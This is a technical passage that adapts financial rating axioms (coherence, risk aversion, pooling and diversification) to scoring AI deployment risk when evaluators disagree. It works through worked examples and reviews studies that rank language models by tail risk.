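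When the measures overlap, g need not even be increasing, as Wang and Ziegel show with an example. A version of their example for A and B is g(a, b) = (4a − b)/3. It assigns 0.767, 0.053, 0.180 and 0 to the four outcomes, ordered from no incident to severe harm. These values form a probability measure, so the score, 0.077, is an expected loss and meets every axiom so far. But the score would fall if B moved some probability from no incident to serious harm.

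Wang and Ziegel prove that if the measures are disjoint, every coherent score with scenario-based law invariance is the highest of some set of weighted averages of the evaluators' ES scores, at various levels. They remark that their proof seems to need disjointness. The odd rule shows that the result itself fails for A and B, whose measures aren't disjoint. A loss of 1 in severe harm alone scores 0 under this rule, but at least 0.01 under any weighted average of ES scores, because ES is never below the expected loss.

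These gaps matter to a regulator who chooses g after seeing the reports. A regulator who fixes the rule in advance needs it to be coherent for any reports the evaluators might give, so the conditions on g become necessary again. If g violates one of them, it does so at particular probabilities for two events, their union and their overlap, and the rule fails for some possible set of reports with exactly those probabilities. The odd rule fails if B raises its probability of severe harm above 0.04 while A's stays at 0.01, because the capacity of severe harm becomes negative.

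### Adding "which evaluator is right" to the state

Another way to meet the theorems' conditions is to redefine the states so that the measures are disjoint. Each state now specifies which evaluator is right as well as how the deployment turns out, and each evaluator's measure covers only the states in which that evaluator is right. The regulator doesn't have to say how likely each evaluator is to be right, because scenario-based law invariance uses only the two separate measures. Guo and colleagues' theorems then apply, including those on what g must satisfy for risk aversion, pooling and diversification.

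The drawback is that the axioms now also govern losses that depend on which evaluator is right. Suppose A and B agree about everything, including that a coin is fair. Let E be the event that the coin lands heads, and let F be the event that it lands heads if A is right or tails if B is right. Both evaluators give each event probability 0.5, so the event-wise worst case gives E and F capacities that total 1. The union of E and F includes every state in which B is right, so its capacity is 1. Their overlap is heads with A right, which has capacity 0.5. The union and overlap therefore total 1.5, which is more than 1, so the rule isn't submodular on the enlarged set of states, even though it gives the agreed expected loss for every loss that depends only on the deployment.

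A regulator has little reason to care about F. The harm from a deployment doesn't depend on whose probabilities were correct, and that may never be known. The redefinition also assumes that exactly one evaluator is right. Both could be wrong, and allowing for that would require a third measure that no evaluator has supplied.

Requiring coherence for every possible set of reports gives the same conditions on g without using events like F, so it is the better justification for them. Either way, the conditions apply only to rules that some g can represent. The worst-evaluator rule is coherent for every set of reports, but a regulator who prefers it would have to check separately whether it satisfies the other rating axioms.

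## Risk aversion and pooling under several probability measures

We check risk aversion first among the other rating axioms. The worst-evaluator rule satisfies it. The event-wise worst case doesn't, even though it never gives a lower score than the worst-evaluator rule.

### Agreement among risk-averse judges

A risk-averse judge of harms minds an increase in loss from 0.4 to 0.5 at least as much as an increase from 0.3 to 0.4. A function φ can describe how much each loss concerns this judge. φ never falls as the loss grows, and it is convex, meaning it never gets less steep. The judge prefers the system with the lower expected value of φ.

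A loss X is smaller than a loss Y in *increasing convex order* if the expected value of φ(X) is no higher than that of φ(Y) for every increasing convex function φ. All risk-averse judges who share the same probabilities then agree that X is no worse than Y. The *risk aversion* axiom of Guo and colleagues requires that X score no worse than Y in that case.

Instead of checking every φ, it is enough to check that the ES of X is no higher than that of Y at every level, from the average over all cases to the very worst ones. Neither of the distributions that A and B report passes this test against the other, because A's has the higher expected loss (0.071 against 0.052) but B's has the higher ES for the worst 10% (0.52 against 0.46). Some risk-averse judges would prefer A's distribution and others B's, so the axiom doesn't restrict how a rule ranks the two.

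Expected loss satisfies the axiom because a straight line is convex. The axiom therefore rules out risk-seeking but allows risk neutrality, so a regulator who worries that expected loss ignores variability needs more than this axiom. VaR violates the axiom, because under B's probabilities every risk-averse judge finds a certain loss of 0.052 no worse than the system in the example, but VaR for the worst 10% is 0.052 for the certain loss and 0 for the system.

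### Agreement under every evaluator's measure

With several evaluators, *scenario-based risk aversion* applies only when X is smaller than Y in increasing convex order under every measure in the list. Guo and colleagues point out that if X is no worse than Y under evaluator A's probabilities and under B's, it is also no worse under any weighted average of them. A reader who trusts A twice as much as B would therefore agree that X is no worse.

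If the score of a certain loss equals the loss itself, the axiom implies that a system's score can't be lower than the lowest expected loss that any evaluator reports. In the example, a certain loss of 0.052 is no riskier than the system under either evaluator's probabilities, so the system must score at least 0.052.

The axiom is easy to satisfy even when evaluators disagree about probabilities. Suppose each evaluator uses a risk-averse score, such as expected loss or ES, under its own probabilities. If X is no riskier than Y under every measure, no evaluator's score is higher for X than for Y. Any combined score that never falls when an individual score rises is then also no higher for X. The mean, maximum, minimum and median all meet this condition. The result holds even if one evaluator reports expected loss and another reports ES.

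This also shows that the axiom is weak. A regulator could satisfy it by using the lowest ES that any evaluator reports, even though a developer could then improve its score by hiring an additional, more lenient evaluator. The axiom concerns risk within each set of probabilities and doesn't require caution about which set is right. Guo and colleagues note that taking a minimum also preserves risk aversion with a single measure, but can violate the diversification axiom.

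### A cautious rule that fails

Using the worst case for each event is a cautious way to handle disagreement between probability measures, but it violates scenario-based risk aversion. In an example with two disjoint scenarios, such as a boom and a recession, loss Y is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1 in both. Loss X is the same coin flip as Y in the second scenario but a certain 0.5 in the first, which makes it less risky than Y there.

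The event-wise worst case gives Y a score of 0.5, because Y's loss exceeds any level between 0 and 1 with probability 0.5 in both scenarios. X's loss is certain to fill the layer from 0 to 0.5 in the first scenario, so that layer contributes 0.5 × 1. It fills the layer from 0.5 to 1 with probability 0 in the first scenario and 0.5 in the second, so that layer contributes 0.5 × 0.5. X therefore scores 0.75. The rule uses the first scenario for the lower layer and the second for the upper layer, although neither scenario is that bad in both layers.

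| Rule | Score of X | Score of Y | Scenario-based risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Worst-evaluator rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Lower ES, worst 10% | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Average ES, worst 10% | 0.75 | 1 | Yes |
| Larger of two draws | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Higher VaR, worst 10% | 1 | 1 | No, though not because of X and Y |
| Event-wise worst case | 0.75 | 0.5 | No |

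The failure doesn't depend on disjoint scenarios. Suppose A and B assign serious harm probabilities of 0.14 and 0.02. Let Y be a flip of a coin that both consider fair and independent of the outcome, and let X equal 0.5 if serious harm occurs and Y otherwise. X is less risky than Y under both evaluators' probabilities, but the event-wise worst case gives X 0.53 instead of 0.5. The excess is always a quarter of the gap between the two probabilities, so the rule fails whenever two evaluators disagree about any event.

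The violation penalises a change that a regulator should want, although a regulator might accept a violation of 0.03 in return for a cautious score. A developer who replaced an uncertain harm with its average in some of the outcomes would get a worse score, and the penalty would depend only on how much the evaluators disagreed about those outcomes.

### Penalising large losses before averaging

A regulator can also build risk aversion into the losses by applying a convex function to them before taking expected values. Guo and colleagues study such rules, which can use a separate function for each scenario. The fund-rating firm Morningstar uses one under a single measure, with the function (1 − x)⁻² − 1. This function would be useless for A and B because it is infinite at a loss of 1, so any positive probability of severe harm, whether one in a hundred or one in a billion, would give an infinite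 score.

Squaring the loss is a milder choice. The expected squared loss is 0.033 under A's probabilities and 0.044 under B's, so B's report becomes the more worrying one, and their average is 0.038. Such an average satisfies scenario-based risk aversion for any list of measures. Guo and colleagues prove that, for disjoint scenarios, convexity is necessary as well as sufficient within this family. However, the score is no longer on the scale of the losses. A certain loss of 0.5 scores 0.25, so the rule isn't coherent.

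### What a larger pool should do to a score

Lenders combine many loans into a pool so that a few defaults matter less. *Pooling monotonicity* requires that the average loss of a larger pool never scores worse than that of a smaller one. The items must be alike and *conditionally independent*, which means independent once we know some common factor, such as the state of the economy. The axiom applies to copies of an AI model only if they meet these conditions. It concerns the average loss per item, so a regulator who cares about total harm can accept it and still worry more about a bigger pool.

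Every risk-averse score satisfies pooling monotonicity. Suppose two similar items have losses L₁ and L₂. Because φ is convex, φ((L₁ + L₂)/2) is at most the average of φ(L₁) and φ(L₂). Both losses have the same distribution, so pooling the items can't raise the expected value of φ. The same argument works for larger pools, because the average loss of n items equals the mean of the average losses of the pools of n − 1 items that leave one out.

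Pooling can increase VaR. Suppose each item independently has an 8% chance of a loss of 1. A single item has a VaR of 0 for the worst 10%, because its chance of a loss is below 10%. With two items, the average loss is 0.5 with probability 0.1472 and 1 with probability 0.0064. The chance of some loss is above 10%, so VaR rises to 0.5. ES, however, falls from 0.8 to (0.0064 × 1 + 0.0936 × 0.5)/0.1 = 0.532.

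| Items in the pool | Expected average loss | Chance of any loss | VaR, worst 10% | ES, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.154 | 0.5 | 0.532 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.566 | 0.2 | 0.247 |

As the pool grows, the chance of any loss, the counterpart of default probability, rises at every step. VaR eventually settles near 0.08, so the single item's score of 0 was misleading.

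Securities based on pools usually have layers, and investors in the *senior* layer lose money only after the average loss passes a threshold K. The senior-layer version of the axiom, *pooling effect consistency*, applies the same requirement to the loss in that layer. This loss is the excess of the average loss over K, divided by 1 − K. With K at 0.1, pooling two of the items in the example raises the VaR of the senior layer from 0 to 0.44 and lowers its ES from 0.8 to 0.48. Its expected loss also falls, from 0.080 to 0.072, although the expected loss of the whole pool stays the same. The senior layer's loss is an increasing convex function of the pool's loss, so risk-averse scores satisfy this version too.

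### The condition for one measure

If a Choquet integral is law invariant under one measure, the capacity of an event with probability p is h(p), where h is the *distortion function*. Expected loss uses h(p) = p, and the VaR and ES capacities also depend only on p. Guo and colleagues prove that such an integral satisfies pooling monotonicity exactly when h is concave for probabilities below 1. The same condition applies to the senior-layer version.

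An example with a shared flaw shows why h must be concave. Suppose a group of items has a common flaw with probability 0.16. If the flaw is present, each item independently has a 0.5 probability of a loss of 1. Otherwise, there is no loss. A single item has a 0.08 probability of a loss of 1, so its score is h(0.08). The average loss of a very large pool is 0.5 with probability 0.16 and 0 otherwise, so its score is half of h(0.16). Pooling monotonicity requires h(0.08) to be at least half of h(0.16), so at 0.08, h can't be below the straight line from 0 to its value at 0.16. Varying the numbers gives concavity everywhere below 1.

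VaR for the worst 10% breaks this condition, because h(0.08) is 0 and h(0.16) is 1. The single item scores 0 and the large pool scores 0.5. Unlike with independent items, adding more items here doesn't bring the score back down.

Risk aversion requires concavity at 1 as well. For example, suppose a rule scores each system by its lowest possible loss. Pooling never raises the score, because a pool has the same lowest possible loss as one of its items. But the rule isn't risk averse, because it gives a coin flip between losses of 0 and 1 a score of 0, and a certain loss of 0.5 a score of 0.5. Guo and colleagues show that the difference between risk aversion and this pooling property disappears if the scores of a sequence of losses can't stay below the score of the loss that the sequence approaches.

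### Evaluators who disagree about dependence

The scenario-based version of pooling monotonicity requires that, under every measure, the items are alike and conditionally independent given a common factor. This factor may differ between measures, so the evaluators can agree about each item but disagree about what links the items.

Suppose two evaluators both give every item a 50% chance of a loss of 1. The first thinks the items fail independently, and the second thinks either all fail or none do. Pooling reduces risk under the first evaluator's probabilities and makes no difference under the second's, so a larger pool should not score worse than a smaller one.

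Under the event-wise worst case, the score rises as more items are pooled. A single item scores 0.5. For two items, the first evaluator gives a probability of 0.75 to at least one failure and 0.25 to two failures, and the second gives 0.5 to each event. Each event accounts for half of the loss, and the rule uses the higher probability for each, so the pair scores 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. As the pool grows, the score approaches 0.75, because the pool's loss approaches that of X in the earlier example.

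The worst-evaluator rule satisfies the axiom, but it gives 0.5 for a pool of any size, so its value does not improve with pooling. Taking the higher of the two evaluators' ES scores isn't much better, since the second evaluator's ES is 1 for every pool. The average of the two ES scores improves as the first evaluator's ES falls.

For Choquet rules with disjoint measures and a continuous g, Guo and colleagues prove that both pooling axioms, scenario-based risk aversion and the diversification axiom are equivalent. If g is not continuous, a rule can satisfy the pooling axioms without being risk averse, as does the rule that returns the lowest possible loss.

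### A simulated pool of company loans

Guo and colleagues tested six rating rules on a simulated *collateralised loan obligation*, a security backed by a pool of company loans. The loans are identical, run for five years and are rated Ba3 on Moody's scale, which has 21 grades from Aaa to C. The simulation has two equally likely scenarios. Depending on a common factor, a loan's expected loss is between 0.7% and 0.9% in the optimistic scenario and between 9.1% and 13.0% in the pessimistic one.

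The study rates the senior layer, with K at 0.1, as the pool gains loans one at a time. To make the rules comparable, it sets the cut points so that every rule gives this layer a Ba2 when the pool has one loan. It takes the cut points for average expected loss from Moody's published table and scales them for the other rules.

Average expected loss, average ES for the worst 10%, and average MAXVAR all gave better ratings as the pool grew, though ratings based on expected loss tended to improve later than the other two. MAXVAR raises each probability to the power 0.3 before integrating, which inflates small probabilities the most, turning 0.01 into 0.25. For A's and B's reports, it would give 0.38 and 0.41.

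The other three rules were the average default probability, the average VaR and the higher VaR, with VaR covering the worst 20%. Their ratings did not improve steadily, and adding loans could make them worse. The theorem already guaranteed that the first three rules would never give a larger pool a worse rating. The simulation also measures how quickly the ratings improve and provides evidence that the other rules can fail by enough to change a grade. The speeds depend on the chosen loss model and cut points.

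A second study by Guo and colleagues used records of lightning damage in five American states from 1960 to 2012. For each state, they designed a catastrophe bond with a 10% chance of some loss and an expected loss of 2.5%. They then pooled the bonds one by one, assuming that the states were independent. A single bond received a B under every rule. Under default probability, the grade fell to Caa with the second state. Under MAXVAR it rose to Ba with the third state, under ES it rose to Ba with the fourth, and under expected loss it stayed at B. An AI regulator who graded by the probability of any incident would likewise give a developer a lower grade for spreading the same average harm over more independent deployments.

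### Ranking AI models by tail risk

AI researchers have used the same order to compare models, but not to combine evaluators who hold different probabilities. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) applied a related order, which can leave some pairs unranked, to classifiers tested on many data sets. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) ranked language models by *second-order stochastic dominance*, the version of increasing convex order for scores where higher is better.

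Their main test combined eight automatic measures of how well 12 models followed instructions on 5,000 examples. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others, regardless of margin. It came close to last by dominance because its worst answers were very poor. In a second test, on toxic language, five models each completed about 20,000 prompts ten times. The larger Llama 2 models did worse than the smaller ones. Falcon 40B came fourth when the researchers scored only the completions and second when they scored the prompts too.

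Strict dominance leaves many pairs of models unranked and is hard to establish from a finite sample. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measured how far each model was from dominating each of the others and ranked the models by the average. This always produces a complete ranking, but it no longer guarantees that every risk-averse judge would prefer the higher-ranked model. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) extended the approach to several measures at once without first merging them into one number.

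More recent work often chooses a single tail level. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The paper ranked the models by ES, which it calls Conditional Value-at-Risk, for the worst 5% of prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean risk than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower tail risk (3.50 against 3.78). Risk-averse evaluators would disagree about how to rank these two models, so the axiom permits either order.

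Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages hide the worst failures. Their results support this less strongly than they suggest, since the other 54 pairs of models have the same order by mean and by tail. They could statistically separate only 80% of pairs by tail risk, and the uncertain ones were mostly neighbours in the ranking, as these two are. The scale of the losses also matters, since Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower tail risk than Qwen3-235B on the study's logarithmic scale but a higher one on its scale from 0 to 1. Two of the three judges were also among the models under test, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out safest by a wide margin. The judges didn't know which model had written an answer, but Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose errors resemble their own, which is a reason for caution.

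Small samples can reverse a ranking. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B up to about 1,000 answers per request, and to more beyond that. After 10,000, Llama had answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, against 63.9% for Qwen. This measure resembles the default probability, since it can only rise as the number of answers grows. It shows that rare failures exist, but a risk-averse ranking would also have to account for how often they occur and how severe they are.

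In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, and how often the ten open-weight models among them repeat themselves endlessly. They used other language models to generate the prompts, and each generator defines its own probability measure over prompts. The estimates varied substantially with both the model under test and the generator. Scenario-based risk aversion suits this situation well because it would require one model to score no worse than another only if its losses were no riskier under every generator's prompts. However, these behaviours mainly waste computing power, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as rates in actual use.

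A stricter test compares two systems input by input. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) describes a method for choosing among heuristics written by language models for tasks such as assigning jobs to graphics processors. The method calculates the ES of the new heuristic's loss minus the old one's on the same input. If the result is negative, subadditivity guarantees that the new heuristic has a lower ES at that level, and its average loss is also lower. The method certified an improvement with 99% confidence in 24 of 35 runs.

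All these single-level methods require someone to choose the level. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model that can adjust to different tail levels during use, but gives no rule for setting the level in a particular safety application. A regulator could avoid the choice by ranking one model as safer than another only if its ES is lower at every level, but could not then rank pairs such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

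## Diversification under several probability measures

A customer who can't decide between two AI systems can use both, sending half of the work to each. If harm is proportional to use, the customer's loss in every state is the average of the two systems' losses in that state. We call this weighted average a *mixture* of the two losses. The *diversification axiom* requires that a mixture never score worse than the worse of the two. For losses X and Y and any share w between 0 and 1,

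ρ(wX + (1 − w)Y) ≤ the higher of ρ(X) and ρ(Y).

Mathematicians call a score with this property *quasi-convex*.

In *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016) trace the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 advised people to divide goods exposed to danger into several portions. They also quote the economist Harry Markowitz, who wrote that a rule which does not imply the superiority of diversification "must be rejected". The axiom is weaker than Markowitz's requirement, because it allows a mixture to score worse than the better of the two systems.

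The axiom applies only to splitting the work between systems, not to tossing a coin to choose one system for all of it. In the earlier example of two systems that each have an ES of 0.4, tossing a coin between them raises the ES to 0.52, but giving each system half of the work leaves it at 0.4.

### Why grades need the weaker condition

A stronger condition, *convexity*, requires the mixture's score to be no higher than the weighted average of the two scores. Grades can't satisfy it. Suppose a guaranteed loss gets grade 1 up to 0.05, grade 2 up to 0.20 and grade 3 above that. Guaranteed losses of 0.04 and 0.08 get grades 1 and 2. Mixing them equally gives a guaranteed loss of 0.06, which gets grade 2, but convexity allows at most 1.5.

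Guo and colleagues point out that this happens on any scale that assigns three or more grades to losses that are certain. At least one cut point then lies strictly between 0 and 1, where a convex function cannot jump. Quasi-convexity avoids this problem because it only requires the mixture's grade to be no worse than the worse of the two grades. If a score is quasi-convex, so are the grades based on it, since a better score never gets a worse grade.

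Convexity and quasi-convexity are equivalent for translation-invariant scores. Suppose X scores 0.3 and Y scores 0.1. Subtracting 0.3 from X and 0.1 from Y in every state gives two losses that both score 0, so by quasi-convexity their even mixture scores at most 0. The even mixture of X and Y is larger by 0.2 in every state, the average of the amounts subtracted, so it scores at most 0.2, as convexity requires. If the score is also positively homogeneous, convexity is equivalent to subadditivity, so the arguments about subadditivity also apply to diversification.

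This shift also matters when testing a rule. Under the event-wise worst case for A and B, the privacy harm in the earlier example scores 0.04 and the financial harm 0.075. Their even mixture scores 0.06, so the rule seems to satisfy the axiom. But if the privacy harm comes with a guaranteed extra loss of 0.035, both harms score 0.075 and their mixture scores 0.0775, which violates the axiom. A regulator who tested only the original pair would have missed this violation.

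### From diversification to risk aversion and pooling

For scores that satisfy scenario-based law invariance, Guo and colleagues prove that diversification is the strongest of their conditions. Diversification implies scenario-based risk aversion, which implies both pooling axioms. Their proof assumes disjoint scenarios and a mild form of continuity that every translation-invariant score has.

A coin flip illustrates the proof. Let loss Y be 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, in both a boom and a recession. Let Y′ be the same loss with heads and tails swapped in the boom only. Both losses have the same distribution in each scenario, so they get the same score. Their average is a certain 0.5 in the boom and equals Y in the recession. Diversification implies that this average scores no worse than Y, as risk aversion requires. For other pairs of losses, the proof uses a long sequence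 of losses distributed like the riskier one, whose averages approach the less risky one. Continuity then extends the result from the averages to their limit.

The proof mixes only losses with identical distributions. De Giorgi and Mahmoud call a preference for such mixtures *strong diversification* and report that it is equivalent to risk aversion under a single probability measure. The full axiom also covers losses with different distributions, such as the lightning bonds in the previous section. Damage patterns differed between the five states, so pooling monotonicity did not strictly apply, but diversification did. The combined bond's ES therefore could not exceed the highest ES among the single-state bonds, about 0.311.

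Diversification implies pooling monotonicity for overlapping measures too, but it doesn't always imply risk aversion. The odd rule (4a − b)/3 is an expected loss for A and B, so it satisfies diversification. It assigns 0.01 to a loss of 1 on a 1% draw and 0 to the same loss if severe harm occurs. The draw gets the higher score even though it is no riskier under either evaluator's probabilities, since A gives severe harm a probability of 0.01 and B gives it 0.04.

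### What the axiom requires of g

A Choquet rule with scenario-based law invariance uses a function g to turn an event's probabilities into its capacity. Guo and colleagues prove that, for disjoint scenarios, such a rule satisfies diversification exactly when g is concave in each argument and submodular. These are the same conditions that make the rule coherent.

To see why, take two events E and F. In each scenario, the probabilities of their union and overlap add up to the same total as the probabilities of E and F. The capacity is submodular if g satisfies

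g(union) + g(overlap) ≤ g(E) + g(F),

where each term stands for g applied to that event's list of probabilities. If E and F differ from their overlap only within the boom, the inequality says that g is concave in the boom probability. If E adds only boom states to the overlap and F adds only recession states, it says that g is submodular. Every other case breaks down into small steps of these two kinds. Because the scenarios are disjoint, events exist for every combination of probabilities that the argument needs.

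Averages meet the condition easily. Average ES applies a concave function to each scenario's probability and then takes a weighted average, so the effect of one probability doesn't depend on the others. Average expected loss and average MAXVAR meet it for the same reason. The condition would still hold if a regulator used ES for the worst 10% with one evaluator and for the worst 5% with another.

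When g is continuous, all the conditions are equivalent, so even pooling monotonicity implies that g is concave in each argument and submodular. As a pool grows, the independent variation between items averages out, and the pool's loss approaches a less variable loss. Comparing the score of that loss with a single item's score gives an inequality for g. Guo and colleagues choose the items so that these inequalities together imply the full condition.

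The equivalence can fail if g jumps. Guo and colleagues give four examples with two scenarios, in which every event has a capacity of either 0 or 1.

| Rule | An event has capacity 1 if | Diversification | Scenario-based risk aversion | Pooling axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher of the two highest possible losses | It is possible in either scenario | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lower of the two highest possible losses | It is possible in both scenarios | No | Yes | Yes |
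| Higher of the two lowest possible losses | It is certain in either scenario | No | No | Yes |
| Lower of the two lowest possible losses | It is certain in both scenarios | No | No | Yes |

The rule in the second row fails for the following pair of losses. Let X be 1 throughout the boom and 0 throughout the recession, and let Y be the reverse. Each scores 0 because its highest possible loss is 0 in one of the scenarios, but their even mixture is a certain loss of 0.5. The last two rules are versions of the lowest-possible-loss rule, which satisfies the pooling axioms but is not risk averse. They violate diversification because two opposite coin flips between 0 and 1 each score 0, while their even mixture is a certain loss of 0.5.

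A regulator is unlikely to use any of these rules, but VaR also has a g that jumps. Guo and colleagues therefore use a separate argument to reject both the average of two VaRs and the higher of the two. If each item has an 8% chance of a loss in both scenarios, as in the earlier pooling example, a single item scores 0 under either rule and a very large pool scores about 0.08. Both rules therefore violate pooling monotonicity, and since diversification implies pooling monotonicity, they violate diversification too.

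The average default probability isn't a Choquet integral, but it also fails, because the chance of any loss rises as a pool grows.

With a single probability measure, risk aversion and diversification are equivalent for Choquet rules, whether or not the rule jumps. The rule in the second row of the table shows that this can fail with two measures. Guo and colleagues do not know whether the two pooling axioms are equivalent when g jumps.

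### Medians, minimums and event-wise caution

Taking the median of several evaluators' expected losses can also violate diversification. Suppose evaluator 1 expects a loss of 1 from system X, and evaluators 2 and 3 expect 0. For system Y, evaluator 2 expects 1 and the other two expect 0.

| Evaluator | X | Y | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
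| **Median** | **0** | **0** | **0.5** |

A single warning doesn't raise the median for X or Y, but the mixture is subject to both warnings, which raise its median. The same happens with milder disagreements. If we replace every 1 with 0.10 and every 0 with 0.02, the median is 0.02 for X and Y and 0.06 for the mixture. The mixture's score is reasonable, and the scores for X and Y are too low. A developer could exploit this by dividing a product into parts that each worry only one evaluator.

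The minimum can violate diversification when two evaluators each expect harm from a different system. If their expected losses are 1 and 0 for X, and 0 and 1 for Y, the minimum is 0 for each system but 0.5 for an equal mixture of the two. Adding a third evaluator who expects no harm from either system would hide this violation, because the minimum for the mixture would also be 0.

*Star-shaped Risk Measures* (2021) studies the family of scores that are minimums of convex scores. VaR belongs to this family because it is the minimum of all the convex scores that are never below it. The median of three expected losses also belongs, because it equals the lowest of the three pairwise maximums. The family is closed under minimums, maximums and averages, so if a regulator combines coherent scores in any of these ways, the resulting score is also in the family. Halving every loss reduces a positive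 score in this family by at least half. Moving work to a harmless alternative therefore never makes the score worse, but moving it to another risky system can.

The event-wise worst case fails even when evaluators agree about each system separately. Suppose two AI systems share a base model, and evaluators P and Q disagree about whether the systems fail together.

| State | P | Q | Loss of X | Loss of Y | Even mixture |
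|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: both fail | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a: only X fails | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b: only Y fails | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| r: neither fails | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both evaluators give each system a 50% chance of failing, so X and Y score 0.5 each. Both also give the mixture an expected loss of 0.5, but the rule scores it at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The rule takes the chance of at least one failure (0.8) from Q, who thinks the systems usually fail separately, and the chance of both failing (0.5) from P, who thinks they always fail together.

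The pooling axioms don't cover this example. Under Q's probabilities, the two systems fail together less often than independent systems would (0.2 against 0.25), which is impossible for conditionally independent items. The worst-evaluator rule gives 0.5 for X, Y and the mixture. It satisfies diversification in general because it is coherent.

### The price of caution

A regulator may want both the caution of the event-wise worst case and diversification. Guo and colleagues do not say how much requiring both would raise the scores, but we can calculate a lower bound for two disjoint scenarios from their condition on g.

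Let x and y be the probabilities of an event in the two scenarios. Suppose the regulator insists that the event's capacity never be below either of them. Then g(1, y) = 1 and g(0, y) is at least y. Because g is concave in x, it can't fall below the straight line between its values at x = 0 and x = 1, so

g(x, y) ≥ (1 − x) g(0, y) + x g(1, y) ≥ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

The earlier rule that takes the larger of two draws is the lowest rule that meets this bound, and it satisfies the axiom because it is coherent. For A and B it gives 0.118, about a third more than the 0.089 from the event-wise worst case. Because A and B overlap, the bound applies only if the regulator must choose in advance a rule that satisfies diversification for any reports.

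The coin flip shows where the increase comes from. The event-wise worst case gives the flip 0.5, but gives 0.75 to the mixture that has a certain loss of 0.5 in the boom and the flip in the recession. A rule that is at least as cautious must give the mixture at least 0.75. It can satisfy diversification only by raising the flip's score to at least 0.75, although the flip's expected loss is 0.5 in both scenarios.

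The increase therefore occurs even when an event has the same probability p in both scenarios. Its capacity must then be at least 2p − p², which is nearly twice p when p is small. A harm with a 1% chance in a boom and a 1% chance in a recession has a capacity of at least 1.99%. Someone who is sure that one of the two scenarios will occur has no reason to use a number that high.

The problem gets worse with more scenarios. Repeating the argument for n scenarios gives a minimum of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so if four evaluators all reported 1%, the capacity would be at least 3.9%. Inviting more evaluators would therefore worsen a developer's score, even if the evaluators all agreed.

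A regulator can reduce the increase by accepting less caution. Let c be the capacity of an event that is certain in one scenario and impossible in the other, and suppose it is the same whichever scenario makes the event certain. One of the two scenarios must occur, so submodularity requires c to be at least 0.5. The same argument as before gives

g(x, y) ≥ c(x + y) − (2c − 1)xy.

With c at 0.5, the lowest rule is the plain average, so it doesn't raise a probability that the evaluators agree on. With c at 0.75, it is halfway between the average and the larger of two draws. It then gives A's and B's reports a score of 0.090, almost the same as the event-wise worst case, and satisfies diversification. But it isn't cautious about every event, since it gives severe harm a capacity of 0.037, below B's probability of 0.04. It also raises an agreed probability of 1% to 1.5%.

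The worst-evaluator rule avoids this drawback and leaves a 1% estimate unchanged when all evaluators agree on it. However, its scores for separate layers of a loss don't always sum to its score for the whole loss.

### Diversifying risk and diversifying ambiguity

An official who diversifies when the odds are known may not do so when they are unknown. Van Oosten and Wang construct an example of this with winnings instead of losses. In one version, a person is pessimistic about known odds but optimistic about unknown ones. This person values a known 50% chance of winning 1 at 0.25, and gains by diversifying because an equal mix of that bet and the opposite bet gives a certain 0.5. But the same person values a bet on an ambiguous event, and the bet against it, at 0.71 each. An equal mix of these two bets also gives a certain 0.5, which is worse than either bet alone.

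A regulator who inferred officials' attitudes from choices with known odds could therefore reach the wrong conclusion. Van Oosten and Wang's model turns an ambiguous prospect into a single distribution before evaluating it. They prove that, in this model, a preference for diversifying known risks extends to all prospects if the capacity is supermodular, or submodular when outcomes are expressed as losses.

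If a capacity isn't submodular, two harms can score more together than the sum of their separate scores, even when we apply a risk-averse score such as ES afterwards. Suppose the privacy and financial harms in the earlier example happen only if a fair coin lands heads. We take the event-wise worst case for A and B and then calculate ES for the worst 10%. The two harms score 0.2 and 0.375 separately, a total of 0.575, but 0.6 together.

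Comonotonic losses never cause this problem for a Choquet score, because the score of their sum equals the sum of their scores. The problem therefore arises only with losses that, like the privacy and financial harms, move in opposite directions between some states.

A regulator could also adopt a weaker axiom. In *Diversification, convex preferences and non-empty core in the Choquet expected utility model*, Chateauneuf and Tallon (2002) introduced *sure diversification*, which applies only when a mixture removes all uncertainty. If several losses have the same score and some mixture of them is a certain loss, the axiom requires that the certain loss not score worse. They show that when people can also mix bets by known lotteries, this axiom is equivalent to the capacity having a non-empty core. For a safety score, that means at least one probability measure does not exceed the capacity on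 any event.

The event-wise worst case passes this test because A's own probabilities never exceed it, but VaR fails. Suppose exactly one of 11 AI systems will fail and cause a loss of 1, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each system has a 9.1% chance of failing, so its VaR for the worst 10% is 0, a perfect score. Yet a customer who divides the work equally among all 11 is certain to lose 1/11, or about 0.09.

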